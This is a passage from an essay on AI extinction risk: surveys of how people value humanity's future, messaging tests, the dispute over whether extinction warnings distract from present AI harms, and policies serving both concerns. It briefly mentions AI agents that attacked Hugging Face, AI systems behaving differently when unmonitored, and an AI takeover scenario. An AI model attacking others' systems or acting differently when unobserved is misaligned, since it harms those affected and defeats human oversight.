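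Even under the 45-to-1 result, later generations carry considerable weight in the case of extinction, because there could be so many of them. If people discounted later lives at a steady 3.9% a year, then by the formula used earlier for extinction now, living people would account for about 60% of the loss and later generations for 40%. However, this calculation counts people who would never be born, while Cropper and her colleagues asked only about preventing deaths.

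### Is the end of humanity a special loss?

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber examined that gap in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). In their British study of Parfit's comparison, fewer than a quarter of one group thought that going from 80% of people dying to extinction was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80% dying.

Schubert and his colleagues suspected that all those deaths distracted people from the future. They gave other groups different versions of the comparison:

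- When the victims were zebras instead of humans, about 44% thought the step to extinction was worse.
- When the catastrophe made people infertile but killed nobody, the share was about 47%.
- When the question spelled out the long-term consequences, so that humanity recovered in one case and never returned in the other, it was about 40%.
- When survival would lead to a very long and far better future, it rose to about 77%.

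The infertility version is the most useful here. Four times as many people lose the ability to have children in the first step than in the second, so someone who cared only about losses to individuals would call the first step worse. Nearly half the respondents disagreed. Some may have been thinking of the last generation, which would grow old with nobody to look after it and watch its projects come to nothing. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people don't care whether humanity continues.

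The 77% figure is weaker evidence because the question described a wonderful future and then asked how bad it would be to lose it, which strongly leads respondents toward one answer. The result suggests that people's concern about extinction depends on how good they expect the future to be, and many Americans expect AI to make it worse.

Caviola and other colleagues later tested whether people think that creating a happy person is good in itself. Across the nine experiments in *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), participants judged it good to add happy people to the world and bad to add unhappy ones. They also thought that a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall. These results suggest that person-affecting views don't describe common opinion well, but they don't show that those views are false. Participants also did not have to give anything up for the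 extra happy lives.

*How important is the end of humanity?*, by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, asked people in the United States and China how high a priority it should be to prevent human extinction. Respondents wanted society to spend much more on prevention. But the median American put the risk of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to be around 30% for prevention to become the highest priority.

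That threshold is high even for people who care only about deaths. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths equals an expected 400 million deaths, roughly five times the toll of the Second World War. People who made this calculation would probably put extinction near the top of their list even if they gave no weight to later generations. So a low ranking is poor evidence that people don't value the future, because they also seem to ignore the size of the danger to people alive today.

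### Which messages work

Campaigners want to know whether to talk about the danger to people alive today or about future generations. Alexander recommended talking about the danger to people alive today. In his reply, MacAskill cited tests by Rethink Priorities in which educated members of the public reacted about equally well to messages about existential risk and about longtermism. As names for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". Participants were also asked which of about ten dangers governments should prepare for, and AI came last.

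Another participant in the discussion pointed out that at least two of the three most successful messages seemed to stress risk much more than the distant future, so it is hard to tell which part of a message people liked. The exchange took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. By September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so the low interest in AI is out of date. The reaction to the word "long-term" may have lasted better, but liking a message requires no sacrifice, and neither does calling two deaths equally bad.

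### Do ordinary people care about the distant future?

Bostrom's critics complained that his model leaves out living people's desire for humanity to go on after them. He replied that public decisions usually rest on a much narrower basis than the interests of everyone alive. Voters and governments, he said, give little attention to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and not much to people now living in other countries. Both sides looked for evidence in how people behave rather than in what they say.

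One of Bostrom's defenders cited falling birth rates as evidence that people don't care about posterity, arguing that they would have more children if they did. But someone can have one child, or none, and still want humanity to survive, just as someone can value medicine without becoming a doctor. Parents also weigh the cost of housing and the years they would spend away from work. Few couples in a world of billions have reason to think that humanity's survival depends on them.

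Climate policy looks like better evidence, because governments plan it decades ahead. The same defender replied that emissions have kept rising through decades of debate because people prefer cheap fuel. That shows their concern has limits, but not how strong it is, because each country would like others to make the cuts. Emissions could therefore stay too high even if voters cared a great deal about people living in 2200. Climate change also harms people alive today, so a voter may support a carbon tax because of near-term harm.

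Governments require nuclear waste containers to last for hundreds of years, which mostly protects people not yet born. Bostrom argues that this spending is tiny compared with what governments provide for their current citizens. He is right about the proportions, but people would not accept even this expense if they cared nothing for later generations.

Bostrom adds that governments may on balance take from later generations, since they borrow heavily to fund consumption today. Public debt is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because later citizens will inherit many of the bonds as well as the debt, and some of the borrowed money builds roads and schools that they will use. If they are also going to be richer, the Ramsey formula can justify passing some of the bill to them even when their wellbeing counts in full. A government could therefore run a deficit every year and still consider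 extinction the worst possible outcome.

Much of this evidence doesn't address the critics' objection. One critic readily conceded that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but objected to the assumption that they are indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. The infertility experiment suggests that this assumption is false for many people. Bostrom could fairly reply that his older papers, which count all possible future people equally, are even further from how the public decides.

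In the calculation based on Bostrom's model, the best delay roughly doubled if living people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. Deficits and birth rates can't show whether people would make that trade, and neither can a poll that asks only whether they are concerned about human survival.

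## Whether concern about extinction draws attention from present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings worry more about the warnings' effect on public debate than about their accuracy. They think the warnings draw attention and money away from people AI already harms through discrimination, surveillance and lost work.

### Two meanings of "near-term"

In this argument, "near-term" can mean harms that AI already causes, such as a hiring program that favours men, or a catastrophe that people expect soon, perhaps in 2035. Researchers who study AI's effects on society usually mean the present harms. They would call a catastrophe in 2035 a "long-term" risk, even though most people alive today would live to see it.

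Arguments go wrong when people confuse the two meanings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited research by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The four replied through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), calling the letter's hypothetical risks the focus of "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of today's systems. But people who expect a catastrophe in 2035 may be afraid for themselves and their children, and objecting to longtermism doesn't address that fear.

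A catastrophe that would kill people alive today does not necessarily matter more than discrimination. The comparison also depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether anyone can prevent it.

The expected date of a catastrophe also matters to a common argument for dealing with present harms first. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They thought most of its signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet", and concluded that harms already happening were more urgent. They added that if the signatories feared existing systems or their immediate successors, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres. Some researchers reject the forecast on which this reasoning depends. For anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within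 a decade, the catastrophe is urgent too, though Lazar and his co-authors could fairly ask why Hubinger's company keeps building more powerful systems.

Other disputes depend less on when superhuman AI will arrive than people think. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued, against Bostrom, that superhuman AI was not an existential threat, citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom had not assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, think the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about how important and useful it was to work on the danger so early.

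Prunkl and Whittlestone would replace the single division with four questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The table applies these questions to four cases.

| Case | AI involved | When people suffer | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's | Now | High | Limited |
| Inequality that such software makes permanent | Today's | For generations | Low | Large |
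| AI takeover in 2035 | Far more advanced | While most people now alive are living | Disputed | Extreme |
| Permanent tyranny in 2300 | Far more advanced | After everyone now alive has died | Disputed | Extreme |

Lasting inequality caused by today's AI harms later generations, so it fits neither the "near-term" nor the "long-term" category. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such cases.

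### The distraction argument

The complaint about distraction rests on four premises:

1. Attention and money are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a share of them.
3. That share would otherwise go to harms that AI does now.
4. Those harms deserve it more.

In 2023, many critics argued that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms. *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which Price and Connelly (2023) quote and criticise in *Nature and the Machines*. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the call for a pause "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

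Others object to the moral theory they see behind the warnings. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write in *Beyond the robot apocalypse* that this theory makes misinformation and threats to privacy look trivial next to the end of humanity. They think the first ethical priority should be to ensure that people living now can lead minimally good lives.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes the most detailed version of this charge. It argues that longtermists multiply a small chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, and that no harm to people alive today or violation of their rights can outweigh the result. It concludes that the two sides can't have a real dialogue while one framework "is designed to override the other".

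This is a fair criticism of strong longtermism, but extinction would also harm people alive today, so someone who counts only them might rank either extinction or present harms first.

### What reading about extinction does to people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether news about existential risk makes people less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. A control group read no headlines. Everyone else read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten these from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times*.

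Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be. Only the third experiment included all three ratings. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average answers.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
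| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the chance that some would appear true by luck. After the correction, both increases in the first row and the 0.18 in the second remain statistically significant. So in the first experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm, which is the opposite of what a distraction would do.

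The fall of 0.42 points is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment didn't reproduce it. A rough calculation from that experiment's results gives a range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 points is unlikely.

Participants also rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, but that question covered only the next ten years. Someone who expected extinction in 2060 should also have given it a low rating, so the answers don't show how much people worry about extinction overall.

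The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers indifferent to bias or misinformation, but they can't show what happens to budgets or laws. Participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a foundation has to divide a fixed sum and a parliament has limited time for debate. Reading five headlines once is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage or lobbying.

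### Laws and money

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at what politicians did while extinction was in the news. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Britain's AI Safety Summit concentrated on existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think that was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than habitat loss.

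They also consider the charge that talk of extinction helps AI companies by attracting investors. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase and could also account for the growth in concern about extinction.

These examples show that governments can deal with present harms while people talk about extinction, but they don't show what governments would have done otherwise. Without the extinction debate, California might have passed more laws on discrimination, or it might have paid less attention to AI. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check whether the examples are typical. Still, the critics who claim that attention has moved usually offer no comparison.

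Loi and his co-authors offer some evidence about money and influence. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also funded a fellowship that placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

This shows that people worried about extinction have money and access to politicians, but not that work on present harms lost either as a result. If Open Philanthropy had never heard of AI risk, it might well have spent the $336 million on malaria or pandemics, and research on biased algorithms would have received no more money. The claim about lost attention is more plausible inside a Senate committee on AI, where members who spend an hour on takeover scenarios can't spend it on hiring software.

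### Which harms deserve more?

Even a small chance of catastrophe means many expected deaths among people alive today. The expert panel put the chance of a disaster by 2030 that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 0.3%, which amounts to at least 2.5 million expected deaths. The superforecasters put it at 0.1%, which amounts to over 800,000. Discrimination and lost work kill far fewer people, but they are happening now.

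Loi and colleagues would reject this calculation. They point out that experts' probabilities for an unprecedented event are personal judgements, unlike the odds of a coin flip. A count of deaths also leaves out dignity and rights, which they don't think large numbers can simply outweigh. These are good reasons not to let one figure decide the matter, but they don't justify treating the danger as zero, which would also be a personal judgement.

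Price and Connelly, who have both directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggest a rule that needs less precision. The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. They estimate that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and offer this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. The superforecasters' 0.1% is 10,000 times higher. The comparison is imperfect, since it sets a single flight against five years of AI development and the forecast included disasters that most people would survive, but neither flaw comes close to accounting for the gap.

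The rule supports paying attention to extinction, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on preventing it. Money does more good where people know how to use it, and Lazar and colleagues argue that society can reduce present harms without waiting for unpredictable scientific advances. The AI researcher Andrew Ng went further in 2015, comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is less convincing now that researchers have real misbehaviour to study, from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But nobody has yet shown how much a given sum would lower the risk of extinction, while a company can check whether a repaired hiring program still rejects women unfairly.

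### Work that serves both

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the division into near-term and long-term camps a mistake. Policies and research habits adopted now could shape how people handle far more powerful systems, so anyone worried about those systems has a reason to care about today's rules. People who work on current problems could also use the long-term camp's forecasts to prepare for what comes next.

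Price and Connelly think it is absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They give the example of apps designed to be addictive. If these contribute to a mental health crisis, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat. Focusing on the most advanced systems can also reveal dangers already close, such as language models that help people develop weapons of mass destruction.

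Some measures would reduce both kinds of harm. In Noema, Blake Richards and his co-authors imagine a faulty AI system in control of nuclear weapons. It could kill millions without being especially intelligent, so careful testing of ordinary software would also help prevent a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues want outside auditors inside AI companies to look for signs of an intelligence explosion. These auditors could also look for discrimination if governments gave them that task.

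People could support such measures for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy but not on the principle behind it. Someone who fears a takeover and someone who fears surveillance could both vote to make companies disclose what their systems can do.

Even campaigners whose only goal is to prevent extinction may have a tactical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Their paper predates the incidents of 2026, which may have changed how people respond.

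### Where the two still compete

Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs remain. A company worried about discrimination might pay engineers to remove biased and abusive material from its training data. People who fear an AI takeover may think this work would do nothing to prevent one, and may want the same engineers to study how AI systems behave when nobody is monitoring them.

A law can also address one danger and miss the other. Newsom vetoed the California bill partly because it covered only the largest AI models, and he thought smaller, specialised ones might be just as disruptive. A law like that wouldn't cover most hiring software, and a law on hiring software wouldn't stop a company from training a dangerous system. Parliaments can pass both, but each needs inspectors from the small pool of people who understand AI.

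Some protections against extinction could make a present harm worse. Lazar and colleagues fear that rules proposed by industry leaders against rogue AI would strengthen the companies that already control the technology. A licence that only a few companies could afford might make a takeover by AI less likely, but it would also give those companies more power.

People also differ in their moral priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that some people think they owe most to the worst off in society, and these people will often choose to work on unfair treatment by today's AI. But a catastrophe in 2035 would kill the worst off along with everyone else. Giving them priority therefore clearly favours work on present harms only if the catastrophe is far away or if money can do little to prevent it.
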